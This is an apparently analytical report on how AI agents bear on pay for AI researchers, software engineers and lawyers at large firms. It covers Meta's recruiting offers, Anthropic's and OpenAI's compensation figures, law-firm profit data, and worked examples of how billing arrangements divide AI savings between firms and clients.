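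Partners' pay depends heavily on what AI vendors charge and what clients will pay. Suppose a firm with ten partners brings in $10 million, spends $1 million on AI agents and has $2 million in other costs, leaving $700,000 for each partner. If the vendor triples its price, each partner's share falls to $500,000. If clients then negotiate a 30% cut in fees, it falls to $200,000, even though the firm does as much work as before.

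Klein and Wieczorek run a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents, and their examples are unusual successes. One is Midjourney, an AI image company with an estimated $200 million in revenue and fewer than 40 employees. A firm with high revenue per employee might be able to pay more, but the figure doesn't show that it does. Small firms also have to outbid large ones for talent. In Gabaix and Landier's model of executive pay, the largest companies outbid the rest because the same talent affects more money there.

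## What has happened to the pay of software engineers and AI researchers?

Leading AI companies pay their researchers, and many of their other staff, far more than most salaried professionals earn, and much of that pay is in shares. But the basic salaries of engineers who use AI to write ordinary software are growing slowly, and the premiums for AI skills reported in the news are based mostly on job adverts and employers' plans. The AI companies' researchers have a great deal of leverage, but it comes mainly from the computing power they direct, which few other professionals have.

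### Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up with other AI companies by hiring their researchers. It tried to recruit Andrew Tulloch, who had worked at Meta for 11 years, left for OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founded an AI start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. Meta offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. That figure was based on him receiving the highest possible bonuses and Meta's shares performing very well. Tulloch refused, but joined a few months later for an undisclosed sum. In September 2026 he told colleagues he was leaving.

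Later reports have confused the offer with the contract. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion and who left in September after a year. This is presumably Tulloch, but the billion-dollar figure comes from the offer he turned down. Also, someone who leaves after a year usually gives up most of the shares in the contract.

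Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's AI models team, accepted a job at Meta. His package was worth more than $200 million, according to *2亿美金！Meta开出天价薪酬，挖走苹果AI大佬* (每日新闻摘录, 2026), a Chinese digest of press reports. Pang may have received more or less than this reported value.

The hiring has continued. Two more of Thinking Machines Lab's co-founders left OpenAI in August 2026, Barret Zoph for Google and Luke Metz for Meta. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in the same month with three senior colleagues to start a company. The press reported figures for Meta's offers in 2025 but has reported none for these moves, so it is hard to tell whether top researchers' pay has risen or fallen since.

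### What the accounts show

Company accounts are more reliable than leaked offers, but they give averages for all staff. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 employees in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Salaries averaged about £794,000 and share awards about £1.5 million. A year earlier, salary and shares together averaged £1.1 million, according to *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (IT之家, 2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report.

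The London office also employs people in sales, marketing and government affairs. AI researchers receive the highest pay packages, so the average is probably too low for researchers and too high for most of their colleagues. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, and the British accounts cover only a small part of its staff.

Anthropic has published figures for the whole company because it listed its shares in November 2026. For the third quarter, it reported $1.7 billion in compensation for about 5,300 employees. Kabir calculates that this is $106,920 a month per person, which is nearly $1.3 million a year.

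The figure is much larger for the shares that employees hold or expect to receive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) adds up options, which give employees the right to buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to employees who stay long enough. At $83 a share, the price in Anthropic's initial public offering, the options covered $147 billion of stock and the units covered $85 billion, for a combined average of $43.9 million per employee.

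The prospectus does not show how Anthropic divided the awards among its staff, so we cannot tell from it what a typical employee has. Employees had not yet earned the restricted stock units, and they must pay about $5.2 billion in total to exercise their options. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more.

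Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of shares by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results.

At such companies, a person's wealth can be far greater than a year's pay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*). That is less than a tenth of Pang's reported package, which probably covers several years. But Amodei's stake as a co-founder was worth about $19.9 billion when the company went public.

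### How computing power multiplies a researcher's judgement

Training a leading AI model takes a vast amount of computing power, and researchers decide how to use it. They choose which experiments to run, how to design the model and when to abandon a training run that is going badly. If a researcher finds a way to train an equally good model with 1% less computing power, a company with a training budget of $10 billion saves $100 million, while one with a budget of $10 million saves $100,000.

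This is the scale-of-operations effect from Lucas's model of managers, with computer chips in place of subordinates. The companies with the largest computing budgets can therefore outbid everyone else, as the largest companies do for chief executives in Gabaix and Landier's model.

Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on computing power rented at short notice (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate, a 1% saving is worth $200 million a year, enough to employ about 155 people at the company's average cost per employee. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, come to about $895 billion over the next two decades. Some of this computing power will be used to serve customers instead of training models, but researchers can make that work more efficient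 too.

A company with a long-term contract pays for its computing power whether it uses it or not, so when a researcher frees some of that capacity, the company gains only by finding another use for it or by renting less elsewhere. Anthropic says that computing power rented at short notice currently costs it significantly more than comparable power under its multi-year contracts. A researcher who frees capacity therefore lets the company give up its most expensive computing power.

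Anthropic also spent much less on staff than on computing that quarter. Employee compensation came to about 10% of revenue, while short-term computing alone took about 29%. Paying each of its 50 best researchers another $10 million a year would cost $125 million a quarter, or less than 1% of revenue, so an employer in this position has little reason to lose a good researcher over money.

A researcher still adds less than the full value of their idea. If the next best candidate would have found a way to save 0.9% of the $10 billion instead of 1%, the better researcher adds only $10 million. Researchers also work in teams, which makes it hard to know who deserves the credit, and rivals may soon copy a good idea.

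On this reasoning, a $1.5 billion offer to one researcher could be rational. With a $10 billion annual budget, the researcher would have to save 3% more than the next best candidate every year for five years to justify it. But Meta plans to spend more than $600 billion on AI in the United States within three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). If the researcher made all that spending 0.25% more productive than the runner-up would have, the offer would pay for itself. This estimate is generous, because the plan must include buildings and power that no researcher controls.

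None of these calculations involves an AI agent. Meta made its largest offers in the summer of 2025, when METR's trial had just found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. Researchers can now give agents much of their coding and experiments, which may have made their judgement even more valuable. Their pay cannot show how much more valuable, because computing budgets have also grown.

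### Scarcity, rivalry and rising share prices

Scarcity also helps explain why companies pay these researchers so much. Computing power helps explain how much a company can afford to pay, but if 500 people could find the same 1% saving, the company would hire whoever asked for the least. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, so few people have had the chance to learn how. These researchers can also take most of what they know to another employer.

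Competition between companies also puts pressure on pay. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), tracks people who moved between employers in the United States, Europe and South-East Asia from 2010 to 2022. The tenth of companies that attracted the most people from AI jobs took 56% of them in 2010 and 73% in 2022.

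But the leading companies' positions were not secure. In the United States, about 73% of the companies at the centre of this network in one year were still there the next, compared with about 90% in the network for other jobs. A lagging company can therefore hope to become a leader by hiring, as Meta tried to do, and the leaders have reason to pay their staff enough to keep them.

Companies that were more central in the network had higher market values the following year. A one-standard-deviation increase in centrality went with an enterprise value (roughly, a company's shares and debt minus its cash) about 2.3% higher, even after Li and colleagues allowed for workforce size and assets. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $23 billion. But people like to join companies with good prospects, so the hiring may not have caused the higher values. The study also counts anyone whose job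 title or description contains an AI-related term, including people at banks and retailers, and its data end three years before Meta's billion-dollar offer.

A company that hires a rival's researcher also benefits because the rival loses them. Suppose a researcher would add $50 million to Meta's profits, but would cost Meta $30 million in lost business by staying with a competitor. Meta could then pay up to $80 million, which is more than the researcher would add to its profits. This may well have happened, but the reported pay packages aren't enough to confirm it, because hiring someone from a competitor always has both effects. It would be better evidence if a company paid more for a rival's researcher than for an equally good one from a university.

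Most of the employees' wealth at Anthropic comes from the rise in its share price. Their options let them buy shares at an average exercise price of $2.91. Companies normally set the exercise price at the value of a share on the day they grant the option. An employee with options on 100,000 shares at $2.91 would make about $8 million at the $83 offer price. The shares opened 34% higher when trading began, which added about $2.8 million to the value of those options.

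Anthropic reports an average compensation cost of nearly $1.3 million a year per employee, and at that rate it would take about 34 years to accumulate $43.9 million. The difference comes largely from growth in the company's value after it promised the shares. Researchers helped cause that growth, so some of the gain rewards their work. But someone who joined early did better than an equally good researcher who joined last summer.

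Share prices cannot fully explain this pay, because OpenAI's London staff earned an average salary of £794,000, excluding shares. However, a high valuation makes it easier to raise the money for such salaries. The computing explanation fits the evidence best when combined with scarcity and competition. The evidence also suggests that much of the largest fortunes came from successful investment.

### Have senior engineers pulled away from the rest?

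Most engineers direct far less computing power than AI researchers do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached about $10,000 a year per developer. If all 802 developers spent that much, an engineer who cut the bill by 1% would save the company about $80,000 a year. Some senior engineers at large technology companies work on systems where a 1% improvement is worth millions, but they had that kind of leverage before AI agents existed.

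For most engineers, then, leverage has to come from getting more work done. If agents mainly multiply the value of senior judgement, senior and staff engineers should have pulled away from the median since 2022. (Staff engineers rank above senior engineers and often set the technical direction for several teams.)

Official wage data show only a slight change in the first part of that period. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American software developer earned about $127,000 in May 2022 and $133,000 in May 2024. Pay at the 90th percentile rose from about $198,000 to $211,000, so its ratio to the median rose from 1.56 to 1.59. These figures end before coding agents came into wide use, and each year's estimate draws on three years of surveys, which smooths out sudden changes.

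The official data have a bigger weakness for this purpose, which is that they leave out shares. Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay, includes shares and records each person's level. Comparisons of total pay can mislead too, though, because senior engineers usually receive more of their pay in shares. Consider two engineers at the same company:

| | Mid-level engineer | Senior engineer |
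|---|---|---|
| Salary | $160,000 | $220,000 |
| Shares received each year, at the price on the day of the grant | $40,000 | $180,000 |
| Total pay at that price | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Total pay if the share price doubles | $240,000 | $580,000 |
| Increase | 20% | 45% |

The senior engineer used to earn twice as much as the mid-level engineer and now earns 2.4 times as much, although the employer has not changed its view of either of them. An investor who saw only their total pay might conclude that AI had made senior judgement more valuable.

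A fair test would compare new offers at the same level in different years and value the shares at their price on the day of the offer. Average pay across levels rises when companies hire fewer junior developers, even if nobody gets a raise. Average pay within a level can rise in the same way if companies become stricter about whom they promote. Without such a test, a rise in senior engineers' total pay is weak evidence of leverage.

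Recent figures do not suggest a surge in base salaries. Human Resources Director's *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium, but pay bands aren’t budging* (2026) reports that base pay in the American digital sector is growing by 2.5% to 3.8%, according to the staffing firm Randstad. If senior engineers received the highest of those increases and junior engineers the lowest for four years in a row, the ratio of senior to junior base pay would grow by only about 5%.

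Employers may be rewarding leverage through bonuses. Randstad finds that they are directing bonuses and performance pools towards specialists in AI automation, cloud architecture and data pipelines. A company can withdraw a bonus more easily than it can cut a salary, so bonuses make sense if managers are unsure how long a skill will stay valuable. But many of these specialists build AI systems for their employers, so their bonuses do not show what an engineer gains simply by using an agent.

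One-off payments also leave base salaries unchanged. Serval, an AI start-up, has offered $30,000 signing bonuses while trying to fill 100 engineering jobs, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). It also pays employees $30,000 for a referral. A company that pays as much to find an engineer as to sign one is probably short of candidates, whether or not AI has made each of them more productive.

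### Why a premium in an advert is not a return to using AI

Surveys of employers are more encouraging. Burleigh (2026), in *Workers feared AI would kill jobs*, reports that 72% of managers surveyed by Robert Half, another staffing firm, plan to increase pay for recruits with relevant AI skills. The figure does not show how much more they will pay, and a plan to pay recruits more does not help existing employees. Robert Half also makes money by placing recruits, so it has an interest in a busy job market.

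The firm's forecasts suggest that AI skills are only one influence on pay. It expects pay for newly hired data scientists to rise by 3.3% in 2027, about twice the 1.7% it expects across all the jobs it covers, but it expects larger rises for financial analysts (3.8%) and executive assistants (3.9%). If demand for AI expertise were the main cause of these increases, data scientists' pay should rise faster than executive assistants' pay.

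The largest gap in advertised pay comes from LinkedIn, where AI jobs offer around $177,000 on average and other jobs offer roughly $80,000. Much of that gap may arise because the two groups contain different kinds of job. Suppose every engineering job pays $180,000 and every other job pays $60,000, whether or not it involves AI. If engineers fill 80% of AI jobs and 10% of the rest, average pay is $156,000 in AI jobs and $72,000 in the others, a gap of $84,000 even though AI skills add nothing to anyone's pay.

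Lightcast, a company that analyses job adverts, makes a fairer comparison. In a report on more than 1.3 billion postings, it found that jobs asking for at least one AI skill advertised salaries 28% higher (nearly $18,000 a year) than similar jobs that asked for none. Randstad repeated the 28% figure in September 2026, but Lightcast first published it in July 2025, so it is not new evidence about the past year.

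The two numbers also imply that the jobs without AI skills paid about $64,000 on average, roughly half of what the median American software developer earns. Lightcast's premium therefore describes the whole job market, and applying it to a senior engineer's salary would be a mistake.

The premium also varies a great deal with the work. Advertised pay is up to 43% higher for jobs that list two or more AI skills than for similar jobs that list none, although this figure may also date from 2025. Lightcast's principal economist, Elizabeth Crofoot, says that many employers add "artificial intelligence" to an advert to attract applicants, while a second AI skill tends to be more specialised. In marketing and in science and research, however, the premium is smaller for two or more skills than for one. The largest premiums are in customer support, sales and manufacturing, where at most about 1% of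 adverts list AI skills. These premiums could shrink quickly once more people have the skills.

Even a careful comparison of job adverts cannot show how much using AI raises a worker's pay. Employers that ask for AI skills may want someone to build models rather than use them. They may also want more experience in other areas, or be richer companies that pay everyone more. And an advert gives the salary an employer hopes to pay, which may differ from what the person hired accepts.

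The return to using AI is the difference between what the same engineer would earn with it and without it. A 28% pay gap between two groups of adverts doesn't measure this, so it gives an engineer on $150,000 who learns to direct agents no reason to expect a 28% rise. In a Randstad survey, more than 63% of employees said their pay still depended strictly on their job title and its pay band, the fixed range of salaries for that job. Under such a system, an engineer who gets much more done may have to wait for a promotion to earn more than the band allows.

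### New recruits earn more than existing staff

The job site Indeed surveyed 1,267 employers and 2,541 employees in India for its first AI at Work Tracker, according to People Matters' *New AI hires earn more while existing employees see little pay growth*. Two thirds of employers said they paid more for people with AI skills, often by 11% to 30%. But among employees whose roles Indeed classed as exposed to AI, 36% said their pay had not changed over the past year and 18% said it had fallen.

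These answers may be compatible. Employers have to pay market rates to recruit, but they can often keep existing staff without a large raise unless those employees have another offer. If an engineer becomes twice as productive, a rival company cannot easily see it, so the current employer keeps most of the gain. The last step in the leverage argument could therefore fail even if agents work as well as their makers hope.

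There may also have been little gain to share. Only 11% of those surveyed said AI had completely transformed their role, while 65% described moderate or gradual changes and nearly a quarter said AI had not yet changed how they worked. The results cover employees in many kinds of job, so they are weak evidence about top engineers. Indian pay may also not follow the same pattern as American pay. The reported figures include no comparison with workers less exposed to AI, whose pay may have stagnated as well.

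The evidence on engineers doesn't link their output to their pay. He and colleagues measured how much more code developers produced with AI, but not what the company paid them for it, while the adverts and surveys cover only pay. More code may not mean more value to the company, since much of it never becomes finished software. An employer could learn a lot by following the same engineers for several years and recording their output, their level and the value of each new share grant on the day it was made.

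## What has happened to lawyers' pay, and who gains when legal work takes fewer hours?

Partners at large American law firms earned more than ever in 2025, and their firms' revenue grew quickly again in the first half of 2026. Much of the growth came from higher hourly rates and strong demand for legal work, including work about AI, so the growth is weak evidence that partners earn more by using AI. When AI shortens legal work, who gains depends largely on how the client pays. In 2026, several large banks started asking for lower bills.

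### Record pay for partners

Major, Lindsey & Africa, a legal recruitment company, surveys partners at the 200 largest American firms every two years. The 2026 survey covers just over 1,000 partners. They earned an average of $1.55 million in 2025, up from $877,000 ten years earlier, according to *AI-boomen ger advokater jättelöner* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish account of Reuters reporting. Partners in Silicon Valley averaged $2.57 million, 4% more than those in New York. New York led the previous survey at $2.3 million, according to The Global Legal Post's *AmLaw 200 partner pay hits record $1.4m*.

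Stenlund describes the latest rise in average pay, 10%, as a change since 2024, but Law360 Pulse's *Pay Up, Hours Down For BigLaw Partners* measures it from 2023, which fits a survey that comes out every two years. Partners' billable hours fell by about 4% over that period, and their average hourly rate rose by 11%, from $1,114 to $1,242. If the rate rise covers the same two years, the average partner billed about 7% more for 4% fewer hours. AI might have saved partners some of those hours, but they may also have delegated more or spent longer looking for clients.

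Few partners answer these surveys. FindLaw reports that the recruiters sent the 2024 questionnaire to 53,587 partners, and ABA Journal's *Average BigLaw partner compensation increased 26% in 2 years* reports 1,718 responses, a rate of about 3%. The 2026 survey received just over 1,000 responses from the whole country, so Silicon Valley's 4% lead may be due to chance.

The survey's average also combines equity and non-equity partners. Equity partners earned $1.9 million on average in 2023, while non-equity partners, who have the title but receive a salary, earned $558,000, according to Major, Lindsey & Africa's *Law Firm Partner Compensation Increases by 26% Since 2022*.

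Figures for equity partners alone come from the Am Law 100, a ranking of the 100 American firms with the highest revenue. LawFuel (2026) reports that these firms' average profit per equity partner rose by 14% in 2025 to $3.59 million, and their combined revenue rose by 13% to $179 billion. Only two of the 100 firms reported lower profits per equity partner, according to Above the Law's *The 2026 Am Law 100 Is Out, And Surprise* (2026). Profit per equity partner rose by 34% to $12.2 million at Wachtell, the most profitable firm, and by 20% to $11.1 million at Kirkland & Ellis, the largest.

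A firm can raise its profit per equity partner through a composition effect, without paying anyone more. Suppose ten equity partners share $30 million, an average of $3 million, with eight receiving $3.375 million each and two receiving $1.5 million each. If the firm then puts those two on salaries of $1.5 million, the other eight still share $27 million, but the average rises by 12.5% to $3.375 million.

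Firms seem to be restricting equity partnership. The number of equity partners at large firms grew by only about 0.7% a year from 2019 to 2024, according to Citi figures in an article republished by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In June 2026, Sidley Austin elected 52 new partners, up from 29 in its previous round. LawFuel's *Sidley Just Made 52 Partners* (2026) treats this as a sign that salaried partnership is becoming the normal promotion.

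Most of the increase in profit is probably real, though. Profit per lawyer at Am Law 100 firms has risen by nearly 54% since 2019, according to ABA Journal's *Law firms saw surge in demand and profits in 2025*, which summarises a report by Thomson Reuters and Georgetown University. Putting partners on salaries cannot raise profit per lawyer, because their salaries become a cost and they still count as lawyers.

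The pay gap between partners in the same firm barely changed in 2025. It might be widening if AI were making the very best lawyers much more valuable. According to ABA Journal's *More top partners are earning over $40M, including bonuses*, the highest-paid partner at an Am Law 100 firm earned on average 12 times as much as the lowest-paid, compared with 12.3 times in 2024. At the median firm, the ratio rose from 9.1 to 9.5. These ratios could miss a few exceptional partners, and consultants told the journal that more people than ever earn $40 million or more.

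### Is it AI, or work about AI?

Wells Fargo, which lends to law firms, collects financial results from more than 140 of them. In the first half of 2026, their revenue rose by 12.4% and the hours their lawyers worked rose by 4.8%, according to LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026). Revenue per hour rose by about 7%, so higher prices contributed more to revenue growth than extra hours did.

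Law360 Pulse's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* also credits higher productivity, but this may not reflect gains from AI. Law firms usually measure productivity as hours worked per lawyer. If an AI agent halved the time a contract took, a firm's productivity on this measure would fall unless its lawyers found other work to bill.

AI creates some of the extra work. Law firms are advising on data centres and their financing. Anthropic's stock-market listing kept many lawyers busy, as Stenlund notes, and AI also brings them lawsuits and regulatory work. Firms are hiring to meet this demand, and the number of lawyers with data-centre expertise who move between American firms is on course to be more than three times its 2020 level, according to *Kirkland leads for data centre recruitment as lateral hiring at US firms* (Peacock, 2026).

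A partner who negotiates the lease for a data centre would benefit from the AI boom even if the firm used no AI tools. This makes the high pay of Silicon Valley partners hard to interpret. They have more AI companies as clients than partners elsewhere do, and they may also be quicker to use AI tools, so either could explain their pay.

Total hours cannot separate growth in the number of matters (cases or transactions) from time saved by AI. If firms took on 10% more matters and AI cut the time each one needed by 5%, total hours would rise by 4.5%, just as they would if firms took on 4.5% more matters and AI saved no time. A better test would track the hours firms spend on similar matters from year to year. It would also help to compare partners whose firms use the same AI tools but whose clients have little to do with the AI industry.

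Demand was already growing before 2026, by an average of 2.5% over 2025 in the Thomson Reuters data. The same report warns that the legal industry has tended to grow quickly just before a downturn, as it did in 2007 and in 2021 and 2022. Clients are also taking longer to pay. The amount of work that clients had not yet paid for grew by 17.7% in the first half of 2026, faster than revenue, and firms may end up discounting some of it.

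### Associates' rates have risen faster than their salaries

On June 2, 2026, the New York firm Milbank raised its associates' salaries by $10,000 to $20,000. Its new scale runs from $235,000 for a first-year associate to $455,000 for an eighth-year, according to David Lat's Bloomberg Government column *Latest Associate Pay Raises Reflect Start of ‘Prestige Law’ Era* (2026). Large firms had last raised their scales in 2023, so the first-year salary rose 4.4% in three years. Milbank's profit per equity partner rose about 12%, or roughly $800,000, in 2025 alone.

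Other large firms usually match a rise like this within weeks. This time about 15 firms announced raises in June, but only five were among the 100 largest, and most of the others were small litigation firms. LawFuel's *A Hundred Days Of Silence* (2026) complained in September that big firms with record revenue had still not adopted the scale. By late October more firms were promising raises in the new year, and Law360's *Fenwick & West To Match $235K Salary Scale For Associates* reports that the Silicon Valley firm was the latest.

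Bonuses followed a similar pattern. In July, Milbank announced summer bonuses on the same schedule as in the previous two years, according to TaxProf Blog's *After Raising Associate Salaries, Milbank Announces Summer Bonuses* (2026). Cahill Gordon & Reindel was the first firm to match them, about two months later, with payments of $6,000 to $25,000, according to LawFuel's *Cahill Matches Milbank Special Bonuses* (2026).

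Since 2015, associates' pay has risen only slightly faster than prices. A first-year associate on the new scale earns 47% more than one did in 2015, while consumer prices have risen by 41%, according to Chambers' *Associate salary war is back on*. Average partner pay rose by 77% between 2015 and 2025.

The rates firms charge for associates' time have risen much faster than associates' pay. The average hourly rate for an associate at the largest American firms reached $798 in 2026, up 33% since 2023, while partners' rates rose by 29%, according to the legal technology company Persuit. Law360 Pulse's *Associate Rates Hit $2,500 Per Hour, Outpacing Partner Hikes* reports the same pattern at the top of the market, where associate rates are approaching $2,500. A few partners charge as much as $4,000.

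These increases do not suggest that AI has made junior lawyers' time less valuable to firms. They could, however, be offsetting a fall in hours. With rates up by a third, a client pays the same as in 2023 for a task that now takes an associate a quarter less time.

Many of the largest law firms expanded their American workforce again in 2025, according to Law360 Pulse's *The Law360 400*. In the Am Law 100, revenue rose by 13% and revenue per lawyer by 8.7%, which implies about 4% more lawyers. Peter Zeughauser, a consultant to law firms, told Lat that some firms were cutting associates, while others were adding them or keeping the same number. He said firms do not yet have enough experience with AI to know how many associates they need.

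Total headcount can rise while firms recruit fewer beginners, because they can hire experienced lawyers from one another. The size of each year's entering class would be a better sign of demand for beginners, but it responds slowly. Large firms usually choose their first-year associates about two years before those associates start, so the class of 2026 mostly reflects what partners expected in 2024. Data from one law school show no sign of a collapse. San José Spotlight reports that at Santa Clara University, in Silicon Valley, the share of employed graduates who took law-firm jobs rose from about 55% for the class of 2022 to 68% for the class of 2025.

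### Four associates and half the hours

The highest-paid partners must get much of their income from other people's work. A partner who billed 2,000 hours a year at $3,000 an hour would bring in $6 million, little more than half the average profit per equity partner at Kirkland. Garicano and Hubbard found that associates mattered most to the pay of the very top lawyers, so those lawyers have the most at stake if AI reduces the hours associates bill.

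Suppose a partner has four associates, and each bills 1,800 hours a year at $800. Together they bring in $5.76 million. Each costs the firm $700,000 in salary, benefits, office space and support, or $2.8 million in all, which leaves a profit of $2.96 million. Then AI agents halve the hours the same work takes, and two associates leave. The table shows who gets the saving, before the cost of the AI:

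| How the client pays | Client's bill | Cost of associates | Firm's profit | Client's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $5.76m | $2.80m | $2.96m | – |
| By the hour, at the same rate | $2.88m | $1.40m | $1.48m | $2.88m |
| Client takes half the saved billings | $4.32m | $1.40m | $2.92m | $1.44m |
| Unchanged fixed fee | $5.76m | $1.40m | $4.36m | None |

Law-firm leverage falls from four associates per partner to two in every case, even though the partner gets as much work done as before. Under hourly billing, the partner's profit from associates falls by half. Under a fixed fee, that profit rises by 47%, because the firm collects the same money and pays two fewer associates.

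The firm's profit rises only if the client takes less than about 49% of the saved billings. Dismissing two associates saves the firm $1.4 million, so it can give up that much revenue without losing profit. If the client takes half, the firm's profit falls by $40,000, or by $240,000 if the firm also has to pay $200,000 for AI.

A firm that bills by the hour can also raise its rate. To earn the old profit from half the hours, it would have to charge $1,211 an hour, 51% more than before. Clients might accept that, since their total bill would still be lower. If the firm raised its rate by 33%, as much as associates' rates have risen since 2023, its profit would be about $2.4 million.

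The firm can keep its associates if it finds more work for them. If it keeps all four and fills the 3,600 freed hours at the old hourly rate, its profit returns to $2.96 million, because it completes twice as many matters but earns half as much on each. With fixed fees at the old level, twice as many matters would bring in $11.52 million and leave a profit of $8.72 million. If the firm passes half the saved billings on to clients, profit is $5.84 million. If no new work arrives and the firm keeps all four associates anyway, its profit under hourly billing is only $80,000.

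Filling those hours could be difficult. If the short-run elasticity of 0.4 from the old textbook table applied, halving the cost of each matter would lead clients to buy about 32% more matters. This would replace about 1,150 of the 3,600 lost hours. One firm could take the rest from its rivals, but not all firms could do so at once. The partner's time is also limited. If a second partner has to supervise the extra matters under a fixed fee, the two share the $8.72 million and earn $4.36 million each, the same as one partner would have earned without the new work.

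These sums explain why a partner who believes in AI might still be slow to use it on work billed by the hour. The client gets the saving at once, and the firm must replace the revenue or dismiss people. Law students who tried Vincent AI and o1-preview saved well under half their time, so the change may be more gradual in practice.

### What the banks want

Three Wall Street banks have started to press for lower legal bills, according to Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. Morgan Stanley and Citigroup have told large law firms that they plan to introduce new payment arrangements. Goldman Sachs has asked firms to disclose how much time AI saves them and expects a share of the savings.

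Eric Grossman, Morgan Stanley's general counsel, called the way law firms pay their top lawyers "extraordinarily unstable". He said the bank would put most of its outside legal work out to competitive bidding by the end of 2026, with alternatives to hourly billing such as fixed fees. Adam Meshel, Citigroup's global head of legal, said the bank already asked firms to bid for work and say how much they were saving through AI, and would probably have a new system within a year.

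In the four-associate example, a rival with the same agents could do the work with two associates. If it accepted the old profit of $740,000 per associate, it could bid $2.88 million, the amount the client would have paid by the hour. Morgan Stanley's combination of fixed fees and bidding could therefore leave firms no better off than hourly billing does. Goldman's approach resembles the third row of the table, but it depends on firms measuring the time saved honestly, and they have an obvious reason to understate it.

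Gretta Rusanow, who heads the Citi team that advises law firms, told the *Financial Times* that she did not yet see a formal, firm-wide move away from hourly billing but thought one was likely. She expects fixed fees for routine work and hourly billing for complex work. That split would let the best-known partners keep their own rates but reduce what they earn from associates' routine hours.

Some firms have made room for AI but still judge their lawyers by the hour. Axinn, a New York firm, lets its lawyers count up to 100 hours a year of AI-related work towards the hours they are expected to bill, according to Stenlund, and Ropes & Gray and Akerman have similar policies. This gives associates time to learn the tools.

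Law-firm leaders are divided over whether technology will change how they bill. Nearly a third expect it to, according to the *2025 State of the Legal Industry Report* (2026) by SurePoint, which sells software to law firms. Bruce MacEwen, a consultant, argues that hourly billing makes no sense if AI can draft a 15-page motion in five minutes. Zeughauser replies that people also expected software for searching electronic documents to end hourly billing, and it did not, according to The Law Reporters' *Law Firm Revenues Soar as Billing Rates Hit Records*.

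Zeughauser's precedent is useful but may not apply to AI. Document-search software affected one stage of a lawsuit, and the growing volume of emails and files gave lawyers more to search. AI agents also do research and drafting, which make up much of an associate's work in both transactions and lawsuits. Three banks that are among the firms' largest clients are now asking about the savings directly. But average rates and revenue are still rising, so the banks' demands are better evidence of what clients will ask for than of what firms will concede.

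### Rules that keep outsiders out

Licensing rules, and not only skill, protect lawyers' pay. American states allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice or represent other people in court, with limited exceptions. An AI company can sell agents to lawyers or to people handling their own cases, but it cannot simply open a law firm. Some states now license paraprofessionals to do a narrower range of legal work, but Law360 reports that these programmes are hard to expand and have difficulty reaching rural areas.

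Licensing keeps the price of legal work up in general, but it does little to explain why a few partners earn so much. The United States has more than a million licensed lawyers, who all have much the same legal right to practise as a partner at Wachtell. If AI makes an average lawyer's work as good as a top lawyer's, licensing will not protect the top lawyer from competition with average ones.

Most states also prohibit nonlawyers from owning a share of a law firm or of its legal fees. Partners therefore divide the whole profit among themselves, and an AI vendor cannot buy the firm to collect it. Arizona dropped the prohibition in 2021, and England and Wales have allowed outside owners for more than a decade. In other US states, investors can earn money from a firm without owning the legal practice by setting up a separate company that sells the firm technology and administrative services.

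The ownership rule prevents law partners from selling shares in their firm to outside investors, so even if AI doubled the firm's future profits, a partner would have to stay to collect them year by year. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, became rich mainly because investors could buy shares in the company and its value rose.

### Clients who follow their lawyer

Bar rules on leaving a firm may matter more to star partners. In nearly every state, they forbid agreements that stop a lawyer from practising after leaving. A partner can join a competitor and continue to act for any client who wants to follow, so the firm has to pay the partner enough to keep both the partner and the clients.

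According to Major, Lindsey & Africa, a partner's pay depends most on their hourly rate and their originations, the value of the work the firm credits them with bringing in. Originations averaged $3.5 million in the 2024 survey, about two and a half times average pay. A brilliant litigator with no clients of their own can threaten to leave, but would take less revenue with them.

Competition for partners is intense. Cravath, a New York firm that once rarely lost partners to rivals, lost at least nine between January and mid-June 2026, according to Lat. Solicitors Journal's *Mixed market trends impact partner hiring* reports that New York recorded its highest number of partner moves in the first half of the year, while moves fell in California and Washington. California's decline is surprising if AI companies are creating a rush for lawyers there, but partners may have less reason to leave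 firms that already pay so well.

AI could strengthen these partners' position. A partner who needs two associates instead of four can move to another firm more easily, because the new firm has fewer people to hire. But origination credit is usually based on what clients pay. If AI halves a client's bills, the partner who brought the client in gets half as much credit, even if the client is just as loyal. To keep the same credit, the partner needs a fixed fee or more work.

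Reputation protects top lawyers too, because clients with a lot at stake will pay a large premium for a slightly better lawyer. A company's directors may also want to show shareholders that they hired the best. This protection is strongest where the result is hard to judge in advance, and much weaker for a standard lease.

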